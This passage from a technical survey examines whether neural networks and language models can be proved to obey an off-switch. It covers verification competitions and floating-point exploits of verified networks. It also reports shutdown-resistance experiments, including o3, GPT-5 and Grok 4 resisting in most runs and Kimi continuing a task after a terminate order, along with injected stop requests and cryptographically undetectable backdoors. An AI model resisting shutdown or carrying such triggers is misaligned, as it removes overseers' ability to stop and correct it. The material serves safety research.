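Some tools entered only part of the benchmarks, which lowers their share. α,β-CROWN combines the methods described above. *Clip-and-Verify*, by its developers Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, states that the tool won every year from 2021 to 2025. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this combination of linear bounds, branch-and-bound and graphics processors.

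SobolBox has by far the most errors because it doesn't attempt a proof. It evaluates the network at well-spread points, refines the most extreme results, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. On one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, the organisers counted 403 of its 1,031 answers as errors, so a careful search can miss many violations even in small networks.

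The overall share of 95 percent overstates what verifiers can do, because 1,080 of the 2,699 instances come from that one benchmark of small classifiers. All 124 instances that α,β-CROWN left unsettled concern image classifiers. Some of the image benchmarks, however, exclude instances that a basic version of CROWN could already prove, so their unsettled shares overstate how often verification fails on ordinary images.

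The seventh competition took place in Lisbon in July 2026. Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026) announced procedures similar to those of previous years. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the same standard file formats and rented hardware in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### What the sizes mean

The number of parameters in a verified network means little without the specification it was checked against. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks from the 2025 competition.

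| Benchmark | Parameters | Specification | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Limits on advisory scores for ranges of five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Same class for every point in a box of 30-number sentence codes | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small changes to 3,072 pixel values | 100 | 29 | 71 |
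| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if each of 3,072 pixel values changes by up to 1/255 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 17 | 1 | 0 |

ACAS Xu is a family of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Albarghouthi's example of a property about a slow, distant intruder comes from ACAS Xu. When researchers first checked properties of these networks, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each. In 47 of them the property is false, which means the trained network breaks a limit that its designers wanted.

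VGG16, the largest network in the table, is a standard image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. Its benchmark is limited evidence that verifiers can handle large networks, because it has only 18 instances and the easiest allow only one pixel to change. When the inputs vary so little, most units stay on one side of zero and need no splitting. The MetaRoom specifications are also narrow, covering camera movements such as a shift of 0.01 mm or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

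The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but more than a third of their instances remained unsettled. They are more relevant here than VGG16 because language models are also transformers. To make verification possible, their designers used only two or three layers, with three attention heads per layer, and changed the normalisation step. The models label about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The results list no refuted instances because the designers had removed those for which an attack found a counterexample.

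### Attention and memory

Transformers are harder to bound because of attention, the operation that lets each token use information from the others. It computes a score for every token, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and takes a weighted average. Raising one score lowers every other token's weight, so a verifier that bounds the weights separately loses information.

Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 0.2 and 1, and each attention score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Bounding each weight separately gives a minimum of 0.155 for each, and so a lower bound of 0.186 on the weighted average. But the weights must add up to 1, so they cannot all be that small, and the true minimum of the average is 0.240.

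Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove a quick way to find this minimum. Some combination of extreme scores always reaches it, and after sorting the tokens by value, the best combination gives the highest possible scores to the tokens with the lowest values and the lowest possible scores to the rest. The verifier only needs to find where to switch. For three tokens there are four candidates:

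- all scores low: 0.400
- high score for the first token only: 0.254
- high scores for the first two: 0.240
- all scores high: 0.400

For K tokens there are K + 1 candidates instead of 2^K.

In experiments on a small attention network with 16 tokens that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the method raised the share of images that a verifier could certify from 20.3 to 77.8 percent when each pixel could change by 0.03. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. In a synthetic test with changes of 0.02, neither the new method nor the older one it was compared with certified anything with 32 or more tokens, and a language model's prompt often has thousands.

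Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method that uses only a separate interval for each score can do better. The scores in a real network are related because they all depend on the same input, so further progress requires bounds that capture those relations, as CROWN did for h1 and h2.

Memory is another limit. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN has to store the weights, the coefficients of its linear bounds, and the adjustable slopes, normally all on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of dividing this data between two processors. Dividing both the weights and the bound coefficients cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on a network with about a billion weights in a single hidden layer. On networks with several hidden layers, however, this method has to use plain intervals for some units. In a test on a deeper network, the final bounds moved by more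 than 700, which left them sound but useless.

Their other method divides only the storage of the weights and reassembles each layer when the calculation needs it. It reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks and gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor. When they added branch-and-bound, the slopes, which neither method divides, took up the most memory. More processors would let a verifier load a larger network, but wouldn't reduce the number of cases it has to split.

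### Networks that steer a physical system

The specifications above cover a single pass through a network. Proving that an off-switch stops an agent by a deadline involves many passes, because the agent acts, the world changes, and the agent acts again. The proof therefore needs a world model as well as the network.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of verification tools, covers neural networks that control physical systems in a feedback loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks and four tools, one of which extends α,β-CROWN. The world model is a set of differential equations for the physical system. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's acceleration. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and the specification requires the distance between the cars to stay at least 10 plus 1.4 times the rear car's speed for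 the next five seconds.

The network chooses a new acceleration every tenth of a second, so the proof covers 50 decisions. A tool begins with a box of possible starting states, in which the rear car's speed, for example, is between 30 and 30.2. It bounds the network's outputs for that box, uses the equations to bound the states that can follow, and repeats. If none of these sets of states contains an unsafe one, the property is true for every starting state in the box.

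Each step makes the set somewhat larger than necessary, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. If every step made the set 10 percent too wide, after 50 steps it would be about 117 times too wide. Tools limit this growth by tracking how the variables depend on one another and by splitting the starting box. The problems are also small. In another benchmark, a network with one hidden layer of 500 units must steer a simple vehicle to a target within ten seconds, and four numbers describe the vehicle's state.

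An invariant can remove the limit on the horizon, as it did for the watchdog. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP uses networks that mark a region of states as safe. The specification requires that the region contain no forbidden state and that the controlled system cannot leave it in one step. If both are true, the guarantee extends by induction to any number of steps. α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 instances and refuted the other six. These networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and at most six state variables, and their world models are assumed to be exact.

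This is the closest existing result to a proof that an agent cannot reach a state where the button is covered. It works because a few numbers describe the system's whole state. Nobody has a comparable description of an office, a computer network or an operator's beliefs.

### When the proof is right and the network still fails

A verifier is a complicated program and can contain bugs. To look for them, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark called SoundnessBench, whose specifications are all false by construction. The counterexamples are hidden so that ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. Of the 50 instances in 2025, CORA wrongly reported 18 as proved and NeuralSAT 12. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had designed the test.

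The organisers first counted those 30 verdicts as correct because their scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the specification exactly when they reran it on their own machine. After allowing a tolerance of one millionth, they counted them as errors. Kaulen and colleagues explain that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violate a specification on one kind of hardware and satisfy it on another, a problem they hadn't met in earlier years.

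In the toy network, for example, the exact margin at x = 1 and s = 0.6875 is 0, so the system should not halt. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, a machine that evaluates the formula from left to right gets about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is above 0, so it halts. With the same weights and inputs, a machine that first subtracts 0.1 from 1.6s and then adds the result to h2 − h1 gets exactly 0 and keeps running.

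At s = 1 the margin is at least 0.5, and rounding errors of this size make no difference. A developer could therefore require a margin well above zero and prove separately that rounding errors can never exceed it. Without such a proof, an attacker can exploit rounding errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) used these errors to find inputs that changed the output of networks a complete verifier had reported as robust. They also constructed networks for which a verifier that computes only bounds gives wrong results.

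A designer can make the difference as large as they like. Add one more term to the toy network's margin:

((1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000) − 1

In exact arithmetic the term is 0, so the proof for s = 1 still applies. In 32-bit arithmetic the first sum rounds to 100,000,000 and the term becomes −1. The margin at x = 1 is then −0.5 instead of 0.5, and the network ignores the button for every x from −0.5 to 1, which is three quarters of x's range. The deceptive networks of Szász and colleagues exploit such differences. A large margin does not protect against them, because the deployed network computes a different function from the one in the proof.

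Some tools account for rounding in their own calculations. PyRAT's developers state that it stays sound under floating-point arithmetic. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved their theorems for exact arithmetic but ran most of their experiments in ordinary floating point. Even if a tool rounds all its own bounds safely, its proof covers the deployed network only if the tool also allows for the order and precision of operations on the deployed hardware.

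The model of the physical system can differ from the real system in the same way. Immrax, one of the tools in ARCH-COMP, cannot represent a controller that updates at fixed intervals. It models the network as reacting continuously, so its results apply to a slightly different car from the one in the benchmark.

Bugs in a verifier are the easiest of these problems to fix. A tool could write out its proof for a small, independent checker, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition. A checker would have rejected the 30 false proofs on SoundnessBench if the checker's arithmetic matched the network's. But the checker wouldn't detect that the network will run at a different precision after deployment.

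### Limits on numbers

All these specifications set numerical limits on inputs and require numerical limits on outputs. The competition's file format allows linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". When a property can't be written this way, its proposers have to build the missing part into the network. One benchmark uses a network that plans the operation of a power grid. The format has no sines or cosines, so the proposers added layers that calculate how far a plan exceeds the physical limits, and the specification limits that amount.

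That approach works when the property can be written as a formula. Another benchmark uses a network that generates images of road scenes with a vehicle at a requested distance. No list of inequalities on pixels expresses "there is a vehicle 20 metres ahead", so a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier proves that the estimate stays close to the request. Because the proof is only about the estimate, it is valid even if the second network misjudges the distance.

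The safeNLP benchmark applies verification to language in a similarly indirect way. Its sentences include questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a classifier with a single hidden layer of 128 units classifies the embeddings. Each specification covers the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a sentence and some of its rewordings. α,β-CROWN refuted 60 percent of these specifications, but a counterexample is a point in the box that may not match any sentence. A proof may not cover a rewording that nobody generated, because its embedding may fall outside the box. Neither result covers the language model that produced the embeddings.

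A developer could build a classifier like this to recognise shutdown requests and connect it to the halting mechanism. The proof would then cover the classifier's behaviour on certain boxes of numbers, but it would not show that every sentence an operator might use to ask for a stop has a code inside one of those boxes.

The property "does not resist shutdown" is much further from the standard form. The permitted inputs would be all the histories in which someone with authority wants the model to stop, and no set of numerical limits defines those histories. One pass outputs a score for each token, so a specification could require the stop token to score highest after every prompt on a list, but that would be a limited form of compliance. Resistance can extend over thousands of tokens, each chosen and fed back into the model, and it depends on what the resulting commands do. A command that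 copies a file may be a routine backup or an escape, and its token scores may be the same in both cases.

One way around this is to have a second program judge the whole response, as the second network judges the road scenes. Methods that bound the probability that a language model gives a bad response start from such a judge, or oracle. The property then becomes a probability that can be bounded mathematically, but someone must show separately that the judge detects resistance.

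## Bounds on what a language model will do when told to stop

Experiments since 2025 show that language models sometimes keep working after a request to stop. The best known come from Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, each of which the model had to run a command to get. Partway through, the model received a notice that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. A run counted as resistance if the model went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

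Explicit instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not always end it. When the user's message also told the models to allow shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Clarifying that shutdown came first, even if it interrupted the task, left Grok 4's rate at 67 percent. Giving shutdown priority over every other instruction reduced it to 2 percent.

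*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, reports that Palisade's study included over 100,000 trials and that the highest rate of shutdown resistance was 97 percent, even with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. The difference from the figures above may arise because Palisade also placed the instruction in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and precedes the user's message.

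### Were the instructions ambiguous?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The user had asked for answers to the maths problems, shutting down would prevent the model from giving them, and the instructions left it unclear which mattered more. DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the test for the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each version 1,000 times. It used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to run the shutdown command.

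| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

DeepMind's clarified instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini. Palisade's clarified wording worked less well when DeepMind tried it. DeepMind did not claim that its wording would work everywhere, and it still saw a risk of accidents from instructions that leave priorities unclear. The models may also have treated the test as a puzzle. In 89 percent of the failures that followed an instruction to allow shutdown, Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge.

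In a reply to the post, a reader objected that ambiguity in the instructions is not a reason to dismiss the behaviour. The reader argued that a model that avoids shutdown because it would block its task is following the reasoning theorists predicted, and that clear instructions only outweigh that reasoning for now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had made the same prediction for idealised agents.

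The dispute about motives matters for predicting future systems, but a model that misjudges its priorities violates compliance just as one with a survival drive would. A specification of compliance has to cover the surrounding instructions, because changing a few sentences in them raised Gemini's compliance from 7 to 100 percent in the experiments.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that Palisade studied only one task, in which resistance did no serious harm, and that most of the resistance that remained after explicit instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to infer a coming catastrophe, but weaker reasons to assume that an untested model will stop.

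### A later test with authenticated requests

An agent may also ignore a shutdown request because it doubts who sent it. To address this, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, gave agents a tool to check the request's digital signature. They cut off 150 recordings of agents at work at ten points each, inserted each of six shutdown requests at every point, and recorded what seven models did next, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agent could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check the signature first.

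The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each model failed to comply. The last column comes from a smaller experiment of 300 tests per model, in which the request arrived as plain text and the agent had no way to check it.

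| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 |

These rates are far lower than Palisade's, though the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. A low average can also include much higher failure rates on some kinds of request. Qwen failed on 18.2 percent of the plainest requests in SWE-chat ("Stop now, please"), three times its overall rate there.

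Doubt about the sender explains only some of the failures. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6 percent of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, but few of them used the signature check. On SWE-chat, 60.8 percent of the failures came after the check had confirmed the request was genuine. Some responses prioritized the unfinished task. After receiving a warning that the token budget was nearly exhausted and an order to terminate, Kimi replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

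An agent that stops for anyone isn't under its operator's control either. Biyani and colleagues also hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks. An agent should carry on when it reads one of these. Without a signature check, Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 planted requests and Grok for 15, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. If a specification defined a shutdown request as any instruction to stop, whatever its source, Gemini's 26 stops would count as successes.

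### What a clean record can show

Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times and it stops every time. With a failure rate of p, the chance of a clean record in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. A standard method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, takes as its upper limit the rate at which this chance falls to α/2, where 1 − α is the confidence level. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the result for zero failures:

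upper limit = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

If a model has no failures in 10,000 requests, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.025^(1/10,000), or about 0.037 percent. That is about 370 failures in a million requests. For DeepMind's 1,000 runs without a failure, the limit is about 3,700 in a million.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent draws from the situations the model will meet. All of DeepMind's runs in one version used the same instructions, so the limit applies only to that version. Fable 5 had no failures in 3,000 tests on SWE-chat, which would give a limit of 0.12 percent if the tests were independent. But the tests came from only 50 sessions. If the model's behaviour depended entirely on the session, there would be only 50 independent observations, and the limit would be 7.1 percent.

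Biyani and colleagues allow for this grouping by repeatedly resampling whole tasks and measuring how much the failure rate varies. This works when there are some failures to resample. Grok had none in 300 SWE-bench tests without the signature check, so every resample also had none, and the method gave an interval from 0 to 0 percent for its failure rate. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for 300 independent tests with no failures is 1.2 percent.

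### Adding up the possible responses

Anyone with the model's weights can learn more from each calculation than a sample reveals. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

μ(t1 t2 … tn) = p(t1) × p(t2 | t1) × … × p(tn | t1 … tn−1)

Suppose an oracle, a fixed and computable test, labels each complete response as a success or a failure. The probability of compliance is the sum of the probabilities μ of the successful responses. A verifier can't list every response, but it can list the most likely ones and bound the total probability of the rest.

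*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier built this way. The results here come from its 2026 revision. The verifier arranges the responses in a tree whose root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token until the response is complete. One forward pass (a single run of the network) gives the probability of every token that could follow a partial response.

At any moment the tips of the tree form a frontier between what the verifier has explored and what it hasn't. Some tips are complete responses that the oracle has accepted or rejected, and the rest are unresolved. The bounds are

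lower bound = total probability of the accepted responses
upper bound = 1 − total probability of the rejected responses

Counting every unresolved branch as a failure gives the lower bound, and counting every one as a success gives the upper bound, so the true probability lies between them.

Suppose a prompt tells an agent to stop, and the model gives "halt" a probability of 0.90, "wait" 0.08, and all other openings a combined 0.02. If "halt" is a complete response and the oracle accepts it, the bounds are [0.90, 1.00]. BEAVER next expands "wait", the most likely unresolved branch, and finds that responses with a total probability of 0.05 continue the task. The oracle rejects them, which lowers the upper bound to 0.95. The remaining gap of 0.05 consists of 0.03 from the unexplored part of "wait" and 0.02 from the other openings.

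A developer who required a compliance probability of at least 0.99 could reject the model now, because the upper bound of 0.95 is too low. One who required 0.90 could accept it. A requirement of 0.94 would leave the question open.

Expanding the most likely branch first resolves every branch above a chosen probability ε in the fewest forward passes. Adding tokens never makes a response more probable, so BEAVER can reach every partial response above ε by expanding only others above ε. Any verifier must expand all of these, and BEAVER expands no others. At each length, there are fewer than 1/ε of them, because they are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to at most 1. Responses of at most L tokens therefore need fewer than L/ε forward passes, regardless of vocabulary size. With L = 32 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 32,000.

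The tolerance ε limits the probability of each unresolved branch, though, not their total. In an example by Wadhwa and colleagues, a small invented model answers a request with shell commands. At a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER stops after eight forward passes with the bounds [0.58, 0.91]. The bounds are this far apart because many small unresolved branches together hold a third of the probability.

### Tests on five models

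Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In the privacy task, a response failed if it contained an email address from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company emails. In the other tasks, it failed if a detector flagged insecure code or a classifier scored the text as toxic. Responses had at most 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others. A prompt counted as safe if the probability of an acceptable response was at least 0.9, and as risky otherwise.

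The BEAVER paper compares its method with a verifier that samples complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Sampling is also sound, but it needs a forward pass for every token of every sample, and repeated responses add nothing to the total. For toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter as many forward passes. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it settled 280 of the 300 toxicity prompts, while sampling settled 34. For insecure code, BEAVER proved only 1.2 times as many prompts risky. On the short privacy responses, both methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes.

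BEAVER found failure easier to prove than safety in some cases that matter for an off-switch. A refusal, for example, can take many forms, each with a small probability, so much of the total probability stays unresolved. An agreement to stop in free text has the same problem. Lowering the tolerance ε narrows the gap between the bounds slowly. For insecure code on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of forward passes from about 220 to more than 6,000, and the average gap was still 0.15.

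The bounds are only as exact as the probabilities used to compute them, and those vary from run to run. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same test on the same model, this variation changed the category of 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts. The bounds also depend on how the deployed program picks tokens. The main tests used temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the number of insecure-code prompts that BEAVER proved safe for the Qwen model rose from 53 to 215.

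### From one prompt to many

Each of these verdicts covers a single prompt. To generalise to a population of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues paired ordinary requests with system prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour and drew 300 pairs at random. They verified each pair and computed a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the share that BEAVER proves risky. The table shows the lower ends of these intervals.

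| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 29% | 14% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43% | 33% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 34% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45% | 46% | 90% |

These certificates show that at least the stated share of prompts is risky. The upper ends of the intervals don't limit the risky share, because prompts that BEAVER left undecided may be risky too. Verifying an off-switch requires showing that at least some large share is safe. The same calculation can show this if one counts the prompts that BEAVER proved safe. For toxicity, a prompt counts as safe even if it draws a toxic response one time in ten. BEAVER proved 142 prompts safe for Qwen3-4B, which supports a claim that at least 41 percent of the population is safe.

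The populations in these tests are also small enough to check in full. The toxicity set contains 5,000 prompts, and BEAVER averaged about four seconds per prompt when it verified 32 at once, so verifying the whole set would take about six hours. That would remove the sampling error, but the result would still cover only those 5,000 prompts.

### Bounds on harm from one side

Nazeri and colleagues search a similar tree for harmful responses only. They compare the network's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, and use the difference to pick branches likely to lead to harmful responses. The bound is sound even if this method picks branches poorly, because the total probability of the harmful responses it finds can never exceed the probability of all harmful responses.

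The method is useful for very rare failures. For one dangerous request to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful response and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2 percent for the probability of harm. The search proved that this probability was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one response in 2.4 million.

A lower bound of this kind can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe, because a search that finds no failures leaves the bound at zero. For an off-switch, it could refute a claim that a model fails to stop less than once in ten million requests. It would add little to the fact that failure is possible. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every response can occur, including those that ignore the request, unless the program discards unlikely tokens.

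Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of the method on 50 prompts per task with two models. In all four comparisons, it proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did (for example, 20 against 47 for toxicity on Gemma-3-12B), and it proved none safe. However, they tested whether the probability of failure exceeded one in ten, whereas the method targets rare events.

### Replacing the network with an automaton

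One could also translate the network into a simpler mathematical object, such as a weighted automaton, and verify that instead. A weighted automaton has a finite set of states, and each token moves it between states with a certain weight. To find the value of a string, one multiplies the weights along each path the string can take, then adds up the products. Computer scientists have long had algorithms to compare such automata and check their properties.

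*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to translate a single-layer transformer into an automaton in two steps. The first step rewrites the attention operation as a recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and updates a running total. This step uses information about the last token from the start, so a program reading the text in order would need a separate copy for each possible last token. The second step approximates the recurrent network with an automaton.

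The second step needs a table with a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and strings of at most two tokens, the table has more than 6 × 10^18 entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the table's exponential growth has kept them from testing the method on real transformers, which have dozens of layers. For now, the method gives no bound on any deployed language model.

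### What a compliance certificate would say

A certificate from a tool like BEAVER might read: "For these weights, at temperature 1, after this exact prompt, the probability that the response stops the agent within 32 tokens is between 0.9990 and 0.9996." These bounds have no sampling error. For a well-designed agent, they could also take little compute. If one token stops the agent and the surrounding program ends the run as soon as that token appears, a single forward pass gives the probability of an immediate stop. If a model assigned this token a probability of 0.999999, that pass would show that the failure rate for the prompt is at most one in a million. Sampling would need about 3.7 million runs without a failure to establish the same limit with 95 percent confidence.

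That advantage shrinks when a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, because the probability spreads over a vast number of possible reasoning texts. Wadhwa and colleagues handle such models by sampling the reasoning and then bounding the answer that follows each sample, so the overall guarantee becomes statistical again. Checking the reasoning alone is not enough. For one model, BEAVER proved the answer risky in 49 percent of the samples where the draft code in the reasoning had passed the security check. In the cases Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft had ended before the insecure line.

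Verifying a sample of prompts gives only a loose limit on the average failure rate across the population. If BEAVER verified about 370 random prompts and proved a compliance probability of at least 0.999 for each, the developer could claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of the population meets that standard. But the model might fail every time on the remaining 1 percent, so the average failure rate could be as high as 1.1 percent. Sampling 10,000 responses across the same population, with no failures, would limit the average to 0.037 percent. BEAVER's deterministic bounds are better than sampling for identifying which prompts are dangerous.

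The bound also depends on how the oracle classifies responses. The scoring rules of Biyani and colleagues could serve as the oracle, since they count a stop command as a success and a postponement, a refusal or further work on the task as a failure. An oracle that only checked for refusals would miss most failures on the two benchmarks, where the models usually just issued the next task command. BEAVER's oracle takes only the response as input, so it can't detect whether a harmless-looking command interferes with the switch.

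An agent also produces far more than 32 tokens, over many responses. After it issues a command, a computer or a person replies, and the network assigns no probability to that reply. A bound on a whole episode would therefore need a world model to supply those probabilities, and the tree would grow with every exchange.

Lastly, these guarantees assume that the prompt is fixed in advance or drawn at random from a population, even if that population consists of hostile prompts. Someone who wants the agent to keep running can search for a prompt outside the population. Covering every possible prompt would mean repeating the analysis for each one, and there are far too many. If a model has a backdoor that makes it ignore any request containing a particular phrase, a sample without that phrase gives no evidence of the backdoor.

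## Hidden triggers, and proofs that use a network's internal structure

A proof that no input makes a model ignore its off-switch has to cover inputs that nobody would think to test. The hardest case is a backdoor, where a network behaves normally except on inputs that contain a particular trigger. The trigger could be a phrase, a date, or a string of digits that only one person can produce. If a model has a backdoor against shutdown, any stop request that contains the trigger is a counterexample to the claim that the model always complies.

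Instead of seeking a proof, an auditor might try to find a trigger or just detect that the model has one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even these easier tasks can be infeasible.

### Backdoors that no efficient test reveals

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a network to judge loan applications. The bank can check the network's accuracy on its own records. But the company wants to keep a secret way to get any application approved, for example by changing the last few digits of the amount requested.

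One way to do this is with digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the network's ordinary computation. The check treats part of each input as a signature on the rest, and changes the output if the signature is valid.

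Random testing will not find such an input. If one value in 2^128 is a valid signature, a tester who had tried a billion values per second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding it. Reading the weights doesn't help find one either, because any efficient method of finding an input on which the original and altered networks differ would break the signature scheme. An auditor who reads the weights might still notice that the network contains a signature check, since this construction doesn't hide it.

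Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that stays hidden from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It works only for simpler networks, with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and never change during training. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers, which it draws from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling this distribution from a truly random one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

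| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Networks covered | Any classifier | One hidden layer with random, untrained incoming weights |
| What the attacker changes | The finished network | The random numbers used in training |
| What the auditor may do | Run the network on chosen inputs | Also read the weights and the training data |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain lattice or hidden-pattern problems are hard |
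| Someone who has seen one triggered input | Cannot make another | Can trigger the backdoor on any input |

The white-box result doesn't cover language models, whose developers train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random weights could survive that training. For the black-box case, they show that further training may not remove a backdoor. Anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function and that gradient descent (the usual training method) does not change.

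Both results limit what a verifier can do. Suppose an agent obeys every stop request except those with a valid signature. An efficient, complete verifier would have to return a counterexample, which would be a forged signature. Verifying ReLU networks was already known to be hard in the worst case, and signatures give an attacker a practical way to build hard cases.

The white-box result also limits what honest developers can prove. Every backdoored network violates the property that no slight change to an input flips the network's decision, so a sound verifier of that property never certifies one. If the verifier certified even a tenth of honestly trained networks, its certificates would distinguish them from backdoored ones, and the theorem rules out any efficient test that does this. An efficient, sound verifier that works from the weights and training data must therefore return "unknown"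 for practically every network of this type, including the honestly trained ones.

This conclusion need not hold if the customer controls more of the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers and require a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm with those numbers. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach also requires a standard algorithm, so it doesn't help a customer who hires the company for its expertise in choosing an algorithm.

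### Triggers that a model learns from examples

Many attackers can only add examples to the training data and cannot edit weights or random numbers. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor installed this way cannot have the secrecy of a cryptographic signature. Suppose that training on 1,000 labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, produces a model that recognises the trigger in new inputs. Anyone else with 1,000 such examples can train a recogniser the same way. If a trigger is too hard for any efficient method to learn, training cannot install it.

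Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rose together. When the secret made the trigger as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

By the same reasoning, ordinary training is unlikely to make a model's disobedience depend on anything as well hidden as a signature. But Kaneko's proof assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor who has never seen the trigger would lack. The theorem also covers only reconstructing the trigger, and Kaneko treats detecting a backdoor, activating it once, and removing it as separate problems.

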